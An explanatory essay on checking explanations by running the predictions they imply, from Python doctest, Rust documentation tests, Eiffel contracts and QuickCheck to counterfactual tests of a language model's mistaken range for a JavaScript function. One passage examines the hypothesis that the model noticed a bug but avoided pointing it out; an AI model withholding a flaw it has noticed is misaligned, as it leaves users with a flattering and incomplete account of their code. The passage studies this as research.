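# Testing a language model's explanations by running the predictions they imply, on the model of executable documentation

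## How executable documentation checks what it says

Executable documentation describes a program in writing and includes statements that a tool can run and compare with what the program does. Language models explain code they have written or read, and why they gave a particular answer. The question is whether people can check these explanations in the same way, by working out what should happen if an explanation is true and then running the program or the model to see if it does.

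A program consists largely of functions, each of which takes an input and returns a result. The input goes in brackets after the function's name, so `factorial(5)` runs the function named factorial on the number 5. The factorial of a positive whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 5 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, or 120. Programmers usually also describe each function in ordinary language, for people who want to use it without reading the code. In Python, this description often sits at the top of the function as a piece of text called a docstring. The docstring has no effect on what the function computes, so someone can change the code, forget to update the docstring, and leave a working program with a false description.

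Peters (1999) introduced a Python tool named doctest with the complaint that working examples eventually break, and that a broken example is worse than a worthless one. The remedy was to paste test sessions already typed at the keyboard into docstrings and have a program rerun them. Two years later, Peters (2001) added doctest to the standard library that comes with Python.

### How doctest works

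Python has an interactive mode, in which a person types a line of code after the prompt `>>>` and the result appears underneath. A doctest example is a record of such a session. The official documentation, Python's *doctest* page, includes one with a deliberate mistake, in a text file that explains how to use a factorial function. Without the sentences around them, the lines are these:

```
>>> from example import factorial
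>>> factorial(6)
120
```

Doctest searches the text for the prompt. It treats what follows the prompt as code and the lines below, up to the next prompt or blank line, as the expected output. It ignores everything else.

Doctest then runs the code, which requires `factorial` to be defined. For examples in a docstring, doctest supplies a copy of the names defined in the surrounding file (a module). It makes a new copy for each docstring so that definitions left over from one set of examples cannot make another set pass. The copy is shallow, meaning that it duplicates the names but not the objects they refer to, so an example that adds an item to a list in the module changes the real list. For a separate text file, doctest supplies no names from the program, so the example has to import `factorial` first.

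While the code runs, doctest captures the ordinary output that would have appeared on the screen. It then compares this output with the expected output in the file, as text. Doctest contains no definition of a factorial. Here the file has the characters 120 and the run produced 720, so doctest prints a failure report with the line number, the expected output and the actual output. If the two had matched, it would have printed nothing. In the 1999 version, a single line makes the comparison by testing whether `got == want`.

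A mismatch does not show whether the documentation or the code is wrong. Peters (2001) held in *Unit testing (again)* that if the run differs from the documentation, the documentation is wrong, and that the tool's main purpose is to point this out loudly. This view fits the factorial file, where the run correctly gives 720 and the documented 120 is the factorial of 5. It fits less well when a "harmless" change to the code breaks a correct example, which Python's documentation describes as a frequent surprise.

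The check can also pass when the text and the code are both wrong. Suppose someone changes the loop in `factorial` so that it stops one number early. Then `factorial(6)` multiplies only as far as 5 and returns 120, so the mistaken file now passes.

### What doctest leaves unchecked

The function in Python's documentation has a longer docstring, with several sentences of prose between the examples. Doctest runs only the examples. Its helper `script_from_examples` converts a docstring into an ordinary program, turning the examples into code and all the prose into comments, which Python skips.

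Executable documentation checks its sentences only through the examples, and some examples do this badly. One sentence says that the input must not be "ridiculously large". The example under it calls the function with 1e100, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and passes because the function raises the expected error. But the notation 1e100 produces a floating-point number, the kind computers use for decimals, and adding 1 to a floating-point number that large leaves it unchanged. The function raises the error only when it detects this. If the same quantity is given as an ordinary integer, adding 1 does change it, so the function raises no error and begins a multiplication that it will never finish. The example is correct, but the sentence above it is misleading for integers, the most natural kind of input.

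A few examples can't prove a general statement. The documentation for the module and the function contains seven examples, and the only valid inputs they test are the whole numbers from 0 to 5, and 30. A function would pass them all if it raised the same errors as the real one, looked up the answers for those seven numbers in a table, and returned zero for every other valid input. The examples would also miss more ordinary bugs, such as wrong answers only for inputs between 6 and 29, or only above 30.

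Options can turn off or loosen the check. `SKIP` leaves an example in the text without running it. `ELLIPSIS` lets three dots in the expected output match any stretch of text, including none, so `7...` accepts 720 but also 7 and 7,000. `NORMALIZE_WHITESPACE` treats any run of spaces and line breaks as equal to any other. With `IGNORE_EXCEPTION_DETAIL`, an error of the right type passes whatever its message. The factorial function raises the same type of error for −1 and for 30.1, with different messages, so code that mixed up the two messages would still pass. Even with no options set, `True` counts as a match when the expected output is just 1.

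Exact matching can fail correct examples, so authors have good reasons to want looser matching. Python does not guarantee the order in which it prints the members of a set. Some printed results contain a memory address that changes from run to run, and the last digits of a floating-point calculation can vary between machines. An author can often rewrite the example instead, by sorting the set or rounding the number, which weakens the check less than loose matching does.

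### Java and Rust

Not every language runs its documentation examples. Java's documentation tool, Javadoc, turns code comments into web pages, and for most of its history it treated example code in those comments as plain text. In *JEP 413*, a proposal to change this, Gibbons and Rappo (2018) observed that errors slip in easily, and often do, when there is no way to check each fragment. Version 18 of Java's development kit adopted their proposal, adding a `@snippet` tag that lets other tools find the code inside it (Korando, 2022, *JavaDoc Code Snippet API*).

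The tag only helps with finding fragments. Gibbons and Rappo list validating, compiling or running them in Javadoc itself as a non-goal, and leave that work to external tools. They make it easier by letting an author keep the example in a separate source file, which a test system can compile and perhaps run, and have Javadoc copy part of that file into the page. Somebody still has to configure the build to do this, and nipafx's *Configuring Maven For Compiled And Tested Code In Javadoc* explains the necessary settings for Maven, a common Java build tool. An author may also put the example in both the separate file and the documentation comment. Javadoc then reports an error if the two versions differ, but it only compares the text and does not run the code.

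Rust, a newer language, has this checking built in. According to Rust's *Documentation tests* page, the documentation tool's test mode extracts the code blocks from the comments, wraps each in a complete small program, compiles it and runs it. An example passes if it compiles and does not panic, Rust's word for halting on an error. The tool does not compare the output with an expected result, so a line that computes `factorial(6)` would pass even if the comment beside it wrongly gave the answer as 120. An author who wants to test the number has to write `assert_eq!(factorial(6), 720)`, which panics if the two values differ.

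In Rust, the label `ignore` skips an example, and `no_run` compiles it without running it, which suits code that needs a network connection. Rust also has two labels that do things doctest's options do not. An example marked `should_panic` passes only if it panics, and one marked `compile_fail` passes only if the compiler rejects it, so an author can test the claim that a certain misuse is impossible. Authors can also hide lines from the reader that the tool still runs, so the tested program can differ from the visible example.

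Such tests can cover only part of a real project's documentation. *OxyMake* (2026), a paper on a workflow engine of about 65,000 lines, counts 63 documentation examples that run every time the project's tests do. The project also has 109 documentation files, and no tool checks the prose or the design rationale. According to the paper, running the examples limits the drift between documentation and code, for the examples under test, but does not eliminate it.

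### Contracts

A contract states a condition that should hold for every input, whereas an example covers only one. Programmers write the condition in the code, so the program can check it as it runs. Bertrand Meyer built this idea into the language Eiffel, which has three main kinds of condition. A precondition, written after `require`, states what must be true before a function starts. A postcondition, written after `ensure`, states what must be true when it finishes. An invariant states what must be true of an object whenever outside code can use it.

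*ET*, a guide to the Eiffel language, uses a bank account as an example. The deposit routine's precondition requires a sum of at least zero, and its postcondition requires the new balance to equal the old balance plus that sum. The account's invariant requires the balance to equal the total of the recorded deposits. Unlike doctest, these conditions also show which code is at fault, since a failed precondition indicates an error in the calling code and a failed postcondition or invariant indicates one in the routine. Eiffel's tools can extract the conditions, without the working code, as documentation for other programmers, so the published description is the same text that the program evaluates.

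Whether an Eiffel program checks an assertion depends on the level of monitoring the programmer chose when compiling it. The default level checks only preconditions, so a deposit of −50 would stop the program, but a deposit routine that added the wrong amount would not. The guide recommends the highest level during development and says it is usually appropriate to switch monitoring off or reduce it to preconditions on release.

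The blame rule also assumes that the contract itself is right. Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract* notes give the example of a square-root function whose postcondition is that the result times itself equals the input. This is true in exact mathematics, but in standard double-precision arithmetic the square root of 2 times itself comes to 2.0000000000000004, so a working function violates its contract. Someone has to decide how large a tolerance the postcondition needs.

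Some conditions cannot be written as executable code. In *Assertions*, a set of lecture slides on Eiffel, Gotshalks (2009) advises using comments for these conditions and shows a routine that inserts an element into a matrix, whose postcondition is only a comment. Running the routine does not test a postcondition written this way.

### Properties and random inputs

Property-based testing generates its own inputs, whereas a contract relies on the program to supply them. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for Haskell in which the programmer writes a general rule, or property, as a small function that returns true or false. The tool tries the rule on 100 random inputs and prints the first one that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes called properties "checkable documentation". Programmers have since rebuilt the tool for around 40 languages, according to a later work also titled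 *QuickCheck* (Reid, 2020).

One example concerns reversing a list. A careless author might write that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the original order. QuickCheck found a counterexample on its first try, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining them and then reversing gives [1, −2, 2], whereas reversing each first gives [2, 1, −2]. The program was correct, so the error was in the written claim about it. The correct rule swaps the order of the two lists, and it passed all 100 tests.

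The weak point is the choice of inputs. Many rules hold only under a condition, and QuickCheck discards inputs that fail it. Claessen and Hughes tested the rule that inserting an item into a sorted list leaves the list sorted. Random lists are rarely in order unless they are very short, so of the 100 lists that qualified, 49 were empty, 32 had one element, and only 19 had more. They point out that a faulty insertion function could easily work on lists of at most one element, so they wrote a generator that directly produces sorted lists of reasonable length. They warn that without such attention to the inputs, many inadequate tests give a false sense of security.

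They also tracked the errors and found roughly a third in the program, a third in the specification and a third in the code that generated the test data. A failed test was therefore more likely to expose a fault in the test or the claim than in the program.

### One claim in five forms

Documentation might state that the factorial of a number is the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to it. An example can capture one instance of this statement, while a contract or a property can capture the rule for getting each factorial from the one before, along with the starting value of 1 for the factorial of 0.

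| Form | The claim as written | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Doctest | `>>> factorial(6)` with `720` on the next line | A wrong result for 6 |
| Java snippet | `factorial(6); // 720` | Nothing by default; if the build compiles it, a renamed or missing function |
| Rust documentation test | `assert_eq!(factorial(6), 720);` | A wrong result for 6, or an example that no longer compiles |
| Eiffel contract | `require n >= 0`; `ensure n = 0 implies Result = 1` and `n > 0 implies Result = n * factorial (n - 1)` | A negative input; with full monitoring, a break in the rule on any call the program makes |
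| QuickCheck properties | `factorial 0 == 1`; `n > 0 ==> factorial n == n * factorial (n - 1)` | A wrong starting value, or a break in the rule at any input the generator draws |

The general forms are stronger against many bugs. If the function fails only at 13, the two examples with 6 will never reveal it. The contract will reveal it when the program calls the function with 13 or 14. QuickCheck will almost certainly reveal it at once, provided its generator covers that range. When a fraction *p* of the inputs drawn would expose a fault, the chance that 100 independent draws all miss it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. If the generator draws evenly from 1 to 20, two inputs expose this fault, so *p* is 0.1 and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 38,000. If only one input in a thousand exposes a fault, the chance of missing it is about 90 per cent.

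But the rule compares the function with itself, so some wrong functions can pass. For example, suppose a function returns 1 for 0 and 0 for everything else. Six times zero is zero, so the contract holds when the program calls the function with 6, and only a call with the input 1 breaks it. Integer overflow can also go undetected. On most current machines, Haskell's standard fixed-size integer has 64 bits and can hold factorials only up to that of 20. Beyond that, the arithmetic wraps around without raising an error. It wraps the same way on both sides of the equation, so the property still passes even though the answers are wrong. The single example `factorial(30)` in Python's docstring, with all 33 digits written out, would expose the fault.

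### Oracles, and the parts of a check

Those 33 digits are so useful because they come from outside the function under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to William Howden in 1978. Formally, the survey's oracle *D* takes a record of a program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. It may be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some records.

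They compare *D* with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which is always right. *D* is sound if *G* accepts everything that *D* accepts, and complete if *D* accepts everything that *G* accepts. The line `120` in the factorial file is unsound because it would accept 120 from the function that stops one number early, and incomplete because it rejects the correct 720. Doctest's loose options can make a test unsound, while its exact matching can make one incomplete, as with the set that prints in a different order.

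The definition covers both the source of the right answer, which is the oracle in a narrower sense, and the rule for comparing that answer with the result. Either can be wrong independently of the other. In the square-root contract, the source is fine but the comparison is too strict. In Peters's pasted sessions, the comparison is exact, but the expected answer is the program's own earlier output, which a person may not have checked closely. Such an example detects changes in the output, but it detects an error only if someone knew the right answer when pasting it in. Barr and colleagues note that where no automatic method is adequate, the final source is still a person, relying on whatever informal knowledge of the program they have.

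Every check of this kind therefore needs five parts, and the small example from Python's documentation has all of them. It makes a definite claim, that the factorial of 6 is 120. Its input is 6, and the import line and the Python interpreter provide a way to run it. The oracle is the line of text giving the expected answer, which is wrong here, and the rule of comparison is that the characters must match. The sentence about "ridiculously large" inputs has none of these parts until somebody decides what number counts as ridiculous, whether it should be an integer or a decimal, and what should happen. Most sentences in an explanation are like this, whether a programmer or a language model wrote them. A person, or another model that writes tests from documentation, has to make those decisions before any tool can run the sentences.

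## How a written explanation becomes a test

Running a model can test an explanation of its answer, just as running code can test an explanation of the code. A mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, gives an example of both kinds of test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake, which the paper's automated pipeline found, and the experiments that followed.

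The prompt asked Gemma to explain a script of about 50 lines that animates rain. The script contains this JavaScript function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds it down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

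In the experiments, another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, investigated Gemma's mistake and attributed it to misleading parameter names. `max` and `min` look like the limits of a range, but in this function `max` is a multiplier and `min` is an amount to add. This is not a self-explanation, meaning the target model's own account of why it gave an answer, because the target model (the one whose behaviour needs explaining) is Gemma. The test would be the same if Gemma had written the explanation.

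### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of code is correct if it matches what the program does. For explanations of a model's behaviour, the corresponding term is faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The explanation about parameter names is plausible because a hurried programmer could easily make the same slip, but Gemma may have made it for a different reason.

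Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone able to judge whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against treating usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but picks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, yet the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

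*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 position paper, argues that language models' explanations favour plausibility and suggests that training on human feedback may be partly responsible. That would make sense, because a person rating an explanation can tell whether it is convincing but usually can't tell whether it is true.

Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a full record of a model's reasoning to compare with an explanation. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these measures rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Karvonen and colleagues use prediction as their measure because, in their view, a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They count only claims that such experiments can test as explanations,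 which excludes claims about the model's internal computation.

### The procedure

A translator, who may be a person or a model, turns the explanation into derived predictions. A derived prediction states what a tester will observe, under stated conditions, if the explanation is true. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. For each claim, write down what cannot happen if it is true.
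3. Choose inputs that would produce one of those forbidden results if the claim were false.
4. Before running anything, fix the comparison rule, including the number of runs and how big a difference counts.
5. Run the program or the model.
6. Record a pass, a fail, or "untestable" if step 2 produced nothing, as often happens with vague claims.

Gemma's explanations of `randomNum` show why it matters to split an explanation into separate claims. According to the investigation record, Gemma typically described the multiplication, the rounding and the addition correctly, then gave a range that contradicted them. A single grade for the whole explanation would be wrong about either the three true claims or the false one.

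### Testing the claim about the code

If the claim that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9 is correct, the call never returns 10 or 11. One run is enough to check what a deterministic program does with a given input, but `randomNum` draws a random number, so one run may not be enough. The call's ten possible results, 2 to 11, are equally likely, so each run has a one in five chance of producing a 10 or an 11. The chance that *n* runs produce neither is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 11 per cent for ten runs and 0.1 per cent for 30.

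The tester can also replace `Math.random()` with a fixed value. Given 0.95, the function multiplies it by 10, rounds 9.5 down to 9, adds 2 and returns 11, which refutes the claim in a single run.

The choice of input matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose the translator takes Gemma's answer as a general rule that the function returns numbers from `min` up to but not including `max`. The call `randomNum(10, 0)` returns numbers from 0 to 9, which matches the false rule, so a tester could run it a million times without finding the error.

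With `randomNum(10, 1)`, the verdict depends on how the translator reads the explanation. The results run from 1 to 10, which contradicts the rule if the range excludes `max` but fits it if the explanation used the phrase "between min and max" and the translator includes both ends. With the original inputs, 10 and 2, the results can reach 11, which is above `max` and so contradicts both readings.

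### Testing the claim about Gemma

If the parameter names caused Gemma's error, the error should become much rarer when the names no longer suggest a range. The test therefore needs a counterfactual, a changed version of the input. Here, `max` and `min` become `a` and `b`, and the rest of the code stays the same. The function still returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 for the inputs 10 and 2.

Gemma's responses are prose, so the tester can't just compare characters as doctest does. The pipeline instead used a yes-or-no question fixed before the experiments began: in effect, did the response describe the range as ending at or near `max`? Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered it for every response.

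Karvonen and colleagues counted the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the error rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. They left out edits with effects in between.

The error appeared in 26 of Gemma's 30 responses with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 with `a` and `b`. The rate fell by 83 percentage points, so the prediction passes easily.

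The yes-or-no question counts a response as free of the error if it gives the correct range or no range at all. The 29 other responses therefore avoided the mistake, but they did not necessarily all give the correct range.

### Why the model has to run many times

A language model writes its response in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses. Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

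One response to each version of the prompt would have been a poor test. Gemma avoided the error in 4 of 30 responses even with the original names. If renaming had no effect, a tester who ran each version once would still have had a 12 per cent chance (26/30 × 4/30) of seeing the error with the original names and not with the new ones. For an error that occurs half the time, the chance would be 25 per cent.

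Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable token at every step, which removes most of the variation. But the tester then sees only one response, which might not change even if an edit cut the error rate from 90 per cent to 60.

The tester has to compare two rates, and each is only an estimate. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the tester draws *n* responses for each, the standard error of the difference is

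√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

In about 95 per cent of such experiments, the measured difference falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The standard error is largest when both rates are 50 per cent. With 30 responses for each prompt, it is then √(0.5/30), or 0.129, which gives a margin of about 25 percentage points either way, so a measured fall from 60 per cent to 40 could easily be due to chance.

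For `randomNum`, with rates of 26/30 and 1/30, the same formula gives a margin of about 14 points. It is only approximate for rates this close to 0 and 1, but the measured difference is 83 points, so a more exact method would not change the verdict. Smaller effects need more responses:

| Responses per prompt | Margin when both rates are near one half |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 points |
| 30 | 25 points |
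| 100 | 14 points |
| 192 | 10 points |

The 50-point limit protects well against chance results. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, the probability of measuring a change of 50 points or more is about 1 in 7,000. The 15-point limit is less reliable. If an edit cuts the true rate from 65 per cent to 35, the tester would measure a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine, and would wrongly record that the edit made no difference.

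### What a pass is worth

The idea of testing a claim by what it forbids comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on telling science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. The case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler easily explained it without having seen the child. Popper came to regard this ease as a weakness. He compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with one who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could attribute both actions to feelings of inferiority, so neither could count against it.

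Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that stars near the Sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Without the theory, people would have expected something else, and the observations could have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from such a risky prediction.

"Gemma was careless" is an explanation in Adler's style. It fits both errors and occasional correct answers, whether the parameters have their original names or new ones. The explanation about parameter names implied a riskier prediction, that renaming the parameters would stop the error. The function does the same thing whatever its parameters are called, so someone without the explanation might well have expected the error to continue.

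In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) counts data as evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. For the false claim about `randomNum`, the probability of exposure is easy to calculate. Ten runs with the inputs 10 and 2 would expose the error 89 per cent of the time, but no number of runs with 10 and 0 would expose it, so passing with those inputs is no evidence for the claim.

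It also matters whether the explanation came before the result. Opus tried several pairs of names and wrote its final report afterwards:

| Names in place of `max` and `min` | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` (original) | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

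Opus concluded from these results that the error depends on the two names appearing together and becomes more common the more strongly they suggest limits. This explanation is more specific than the first and fits the table well, but Opus had the table when writing it, so the same figures can't also be a risky test. A new pair such as `highest` and `lowest` would be one, because the explanation implies a high error rate for it.

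Evidence from other models gives the general idea some independent support. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of programs, then changed the names in the programs but not what they do. One version used misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The misleading names lowered all four models' accuracy on two sets of programs, by 0.3 to 8.9 percentage points. Some of these drops are too small to mean much, because the sets had only 37 and 96 programs. The study did not include Gemma, so it makes the explanation more believable but does not test it directly.

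### What a failure refutes

If the error had continued after the renaming, the explanation about parameter names might still have been true. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point early in the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out, a hypothesis has observable consequences only in combination with other assumptions. Write *E* for the explanation, *A*₁ to *A*ₖ for the assumptions, and *O* for the predicted observation. The prediction has the form

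if *E* and *A*₁ and … and *A*ₖ, then *O*.

If *O* does not occur, at least one item on the list is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone. The renaming test assumes that the edit changed nothing else that affects the answer, that `a` and `b` don't suggest a range, that Sonnet read the responses correctly, and that 30 responses are enough to show the effect.

The table of names shows how much one such assumption can matter. A translator might test "the parameter names misled the model" by changing the names to `upper` and `lower`, which reduces the error rate from 87 per cent to 57. Under the rule that Karvonen and colleagues used, that 30-point change is too small for the explanation to count as true and too large for it to count as false. The translator's choice of names alone has turned what would have been a clear pass into no verdict.

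A defender of the explanation could reply that `upper` and `lower` suggest limits too. That reply is reasonable, but Popper warned that people can always save a theory by adding an assumption after the fact, so the added assumption needs its own test. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. The assumption about `upper` and `lower` has had something like a test, since names that don't suggest limits produced far fewer errors.

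Fixing the comparison rule in advance also does not settle which of several competing explanations a result supports. Opus considered three. One was that the surrounding rain animation confused Gemma. In that case the error should be less common when the function appears alone, but it occurred in 93 per cent of responses to the function alone. Another was that Gemma misunderstood the parameters' roles, in which case a comment explaining them should help. With the comment, the error rate fell 13 points to 73 per cent, but a drop of that size could be chance with samples this small.

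The remaining explanation was that Gemma noticed the bug but avoided pointing it out. When the prompt explicitly asked for bugs, the error rate fell from 87 per cent to 43. Opus marked this explanation as refuted because the error was still common, but that is too strong. The fall is well beyond sampling error and removed about half of the mistakes. Asking for bugs may have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, which would fit the explanation about names, or reluctance to criticise may have played some part. The experiment does not separate these two possibilities.

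A confirmed failure does not always make an explanation useless. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations are approximations that leave information out, so some inputs will contradict them. A tester who looks for one counterexample will usually find it, but showing that an explanation always holds would require checking an enormous number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, the parameter-name explanation accounts for most of Gemma's errors on one prompt, but not for the one response in 30 that got the range wrong even when the parameters were named `a` and `b`.

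### Who supplies the expected result

The comparison with doctest is weakest over the source of the expected result. In the factorial example from Python's documentation, the author wrote both the call `factorial(6)` and the expected answer, 120. The answer was wrong, but there was no doubt about what the text claimed, and doctest could check it without interpreting any prose. The three tests compare as follows:

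| Part of the check | Factorial doctest | Gemma's claim about `randomNum` | The claim about parameter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The factorial of 6 is 120 | `randomNum(10, 2)` returns 2 to 9 | The names `max` and `min` misled Gemma |
| Input | 6, from the author | 10 and 2, from the explanation | The prompt with `a` and `b`, from the translator |
| What runs | The Python function | The JavaScript function | Gemma, 30 times for each version |
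| Expected result | 120, from the author | No 10 or 11, directly from the claim | Far fewer errors, inferred by the translator |
| Comparison | The characters match | Any result outside 2 to 9 is a failure | A yes-or-no question and a minimum change in the rate |

The claim about the code is close to a doctest because it includes the inputs and the range of results. The claim about parameter names does not specify which new names to try, how far the error rate should fall, or whether changing one name should be enough. The translator has to supply these details, and if they are wrong, the result may be a good test of a different claim.

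If an explanation includes its own test, the translator has less to work out. One version of the `randomNum` explanation that Karvonen and colleagues print ends by suggesting that the reader rename the parameters to `a` and `b`. This makes the explanation partly like a doctest, because its writer has committed to an input and an outcome, but it doesn't give an expected error rate.

Language models can translate explanations into tests, and *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they get this wrong when the explanations are scientific hypotheses. Its system, POPPER, starts from a statement such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use to send signals). Nobody can test this statement directly against a table of data, so a language model derives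 a measurable prediction from it, such as that ZAP70's activity should rise and fall with that of related genes across different tissues.

POPPER looks for evidence against the opposite statement, that the gene has no such role. A correlation counts against that statement only if there would be no correlation when ZAP70 has no role. But two genes can be active in the same tissues for unrelated reasons, and the correlation could then support a false hypothesis. POPPER therefore uses another model to judge how strongly each test follows from the hypothesis, and discards those that follow only weakly.

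Three of the paper's authors rated 90 of the derived tests by the same standard. They accepted 77 per cent as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the checking model accepted 85 per cent, so by their ratings the model was too lenient.

To measure the effect of the checking model, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that the hypotheses were false, then counted how often the system still accepted them. Their target was at most 10 per cent. For hypotheses about interleukin-2, the rate was 8 per cent with the checking model and 34 per cent without it.

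They also sorted the system's failures by cause. Misreading the statistical result was the most common, at 35.9 per cent. Ineffective test designs made up 28.1 per cent, and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis another 17.2 per cent, so nearly half of all failures came from turning the hypothesis into a test. Mistakes in carrying out the test, such as faulty code, caused only 8.6 per cent.

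## Experiments that test explanations of code by running the code

Researchers checked programmers' comments against code long before language models could write either. The main difficulty was getting software to interpret the comments, so each early tool handled only a few kinds of sentence.

*iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) extracted rules about function calls and locks from the comments of four large programs, including the Linux kernel, and checked the code against those rules without running it. A lock keeps two parts of a program from using the same data at once. In one Linux driver, a comment required callers of a function to hold a lock first, and the tool found a caller that did not. It found 60 mismatches between comments and code, which the researchers sorted into 33 bugs and 27 bad comments.

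*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) ran the code, but tested only how Java methods handle `null`, the value that stands for "no object". If a word such as "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null" in the description of an input, the tool predicted that the method would throw an exception (Java's way of reporting an error) when it received `null`. It then checked the prediction with randomly generated tests. Across seven Java projects, it found 29 true inconsistencies between descriptions and code, and raised 39 false alarms.

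The false alarms outnumbered the real finds even though the tool interpreted 97 to 100 per cent of a sample of descriptions correctly. Only 11 of the 39 false alarms came from misreading the comment on the method under test. One comment described a filter as "if non-null, used to permit documents to be collected", and the tool took "non" to mean that null was forbidden. In the other 28 cases, the tool lacked a rule for one of the inputs, or had a wrong or missing rule for a method that the test had called earlier.

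Jdoctor covered more kinds of sentence, translating the parts of a Java comment that describe inputs, results and exceptions into conditions that Java can evaluate. For example, it turned "if vertex is not found in the graph" into a call to the graph's `contains` method by matching "found" with "contains" by meaning. In *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*, Blasi, Goffi and colleagues (2018) reported that 92 per cent of Jdoctor's translations were right and that it produced 83 per cent of the translations it should have.

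Denaro and Gugliemo (2025), in *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments*, used Jdoctor's conditions to choose tests as well as to judge their results. In their example, a method that puts a gift in a drawer should return false if the gift is already there, but it always returns true. A standard test generator, which tries to run every line, never added the same gift twice in 30 attempts, because adding one gift runs every line. Their tool, JuDoT, aims a test at each documented condition, so it added the same gift again and found the bug. On 118 Java classes, it reported 107 violations, which the researchers traced to 45 real failures. The rest were false alarms from imprecise readings of the comments.

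### Testing comments that a language model wrote

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) checked code comments written by language models. They had a language model generate tests from each comment, ran the tests, and used the results to judge the comment's accuracy. They called this method document testing.

They first measured how often such comments are wrong. They had StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each write comments for 180 public methods from open-source Java projects, for a total of 540 comments. One researcher compared every comment with the developer's own comment, the method's code and the other methods it calls, and counted the comment as inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. All three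 models are far out of date, so these are not current error rates.

Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing methods for finding the inaccurate comments. These included tools trained to detect mismatches between comments and code, measures of how similar a comment is to the code or to the developer's comment, and asking GPT-3 whether the comment fitted the code. On the 141 GPT-3 comments that the researchers could label with confidence, none of the nine had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The sample may have been too small to detect a weak relationship, but document testing later showed a clear relationship with accuracy on comments from the same set.

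The errors in GPT-3's comments fell into four types:

| Type of error | Example | Can a test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The comment allows every compression method on a list, but the developer's comment allows only four | Usually not, because the answer depends on what the developer wanted |
| Wrong reference | The comment mentions a method called `addOption`, which does not exist | Not in this study, which ignored tests that failed to compile |
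| Missing context | The comment claims that a returned object records positions in the source code, but the object has no such fields | Often |
| Misdescribed code | The comment promises an exception when an input is not positive, but the code returns `NaN` ("not a number") | Often |

The last two types were the more common. They concern what the program does, so running it can contradict them.

The procedure prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the model the comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs), and the model lists the testable properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". In response to the second, the model writes three tests for each property, using example tests that show how to set up the necessary objects. Neither prompt includes the body of the method, because a model given the body might write tests that fit the code instead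 of the comment.

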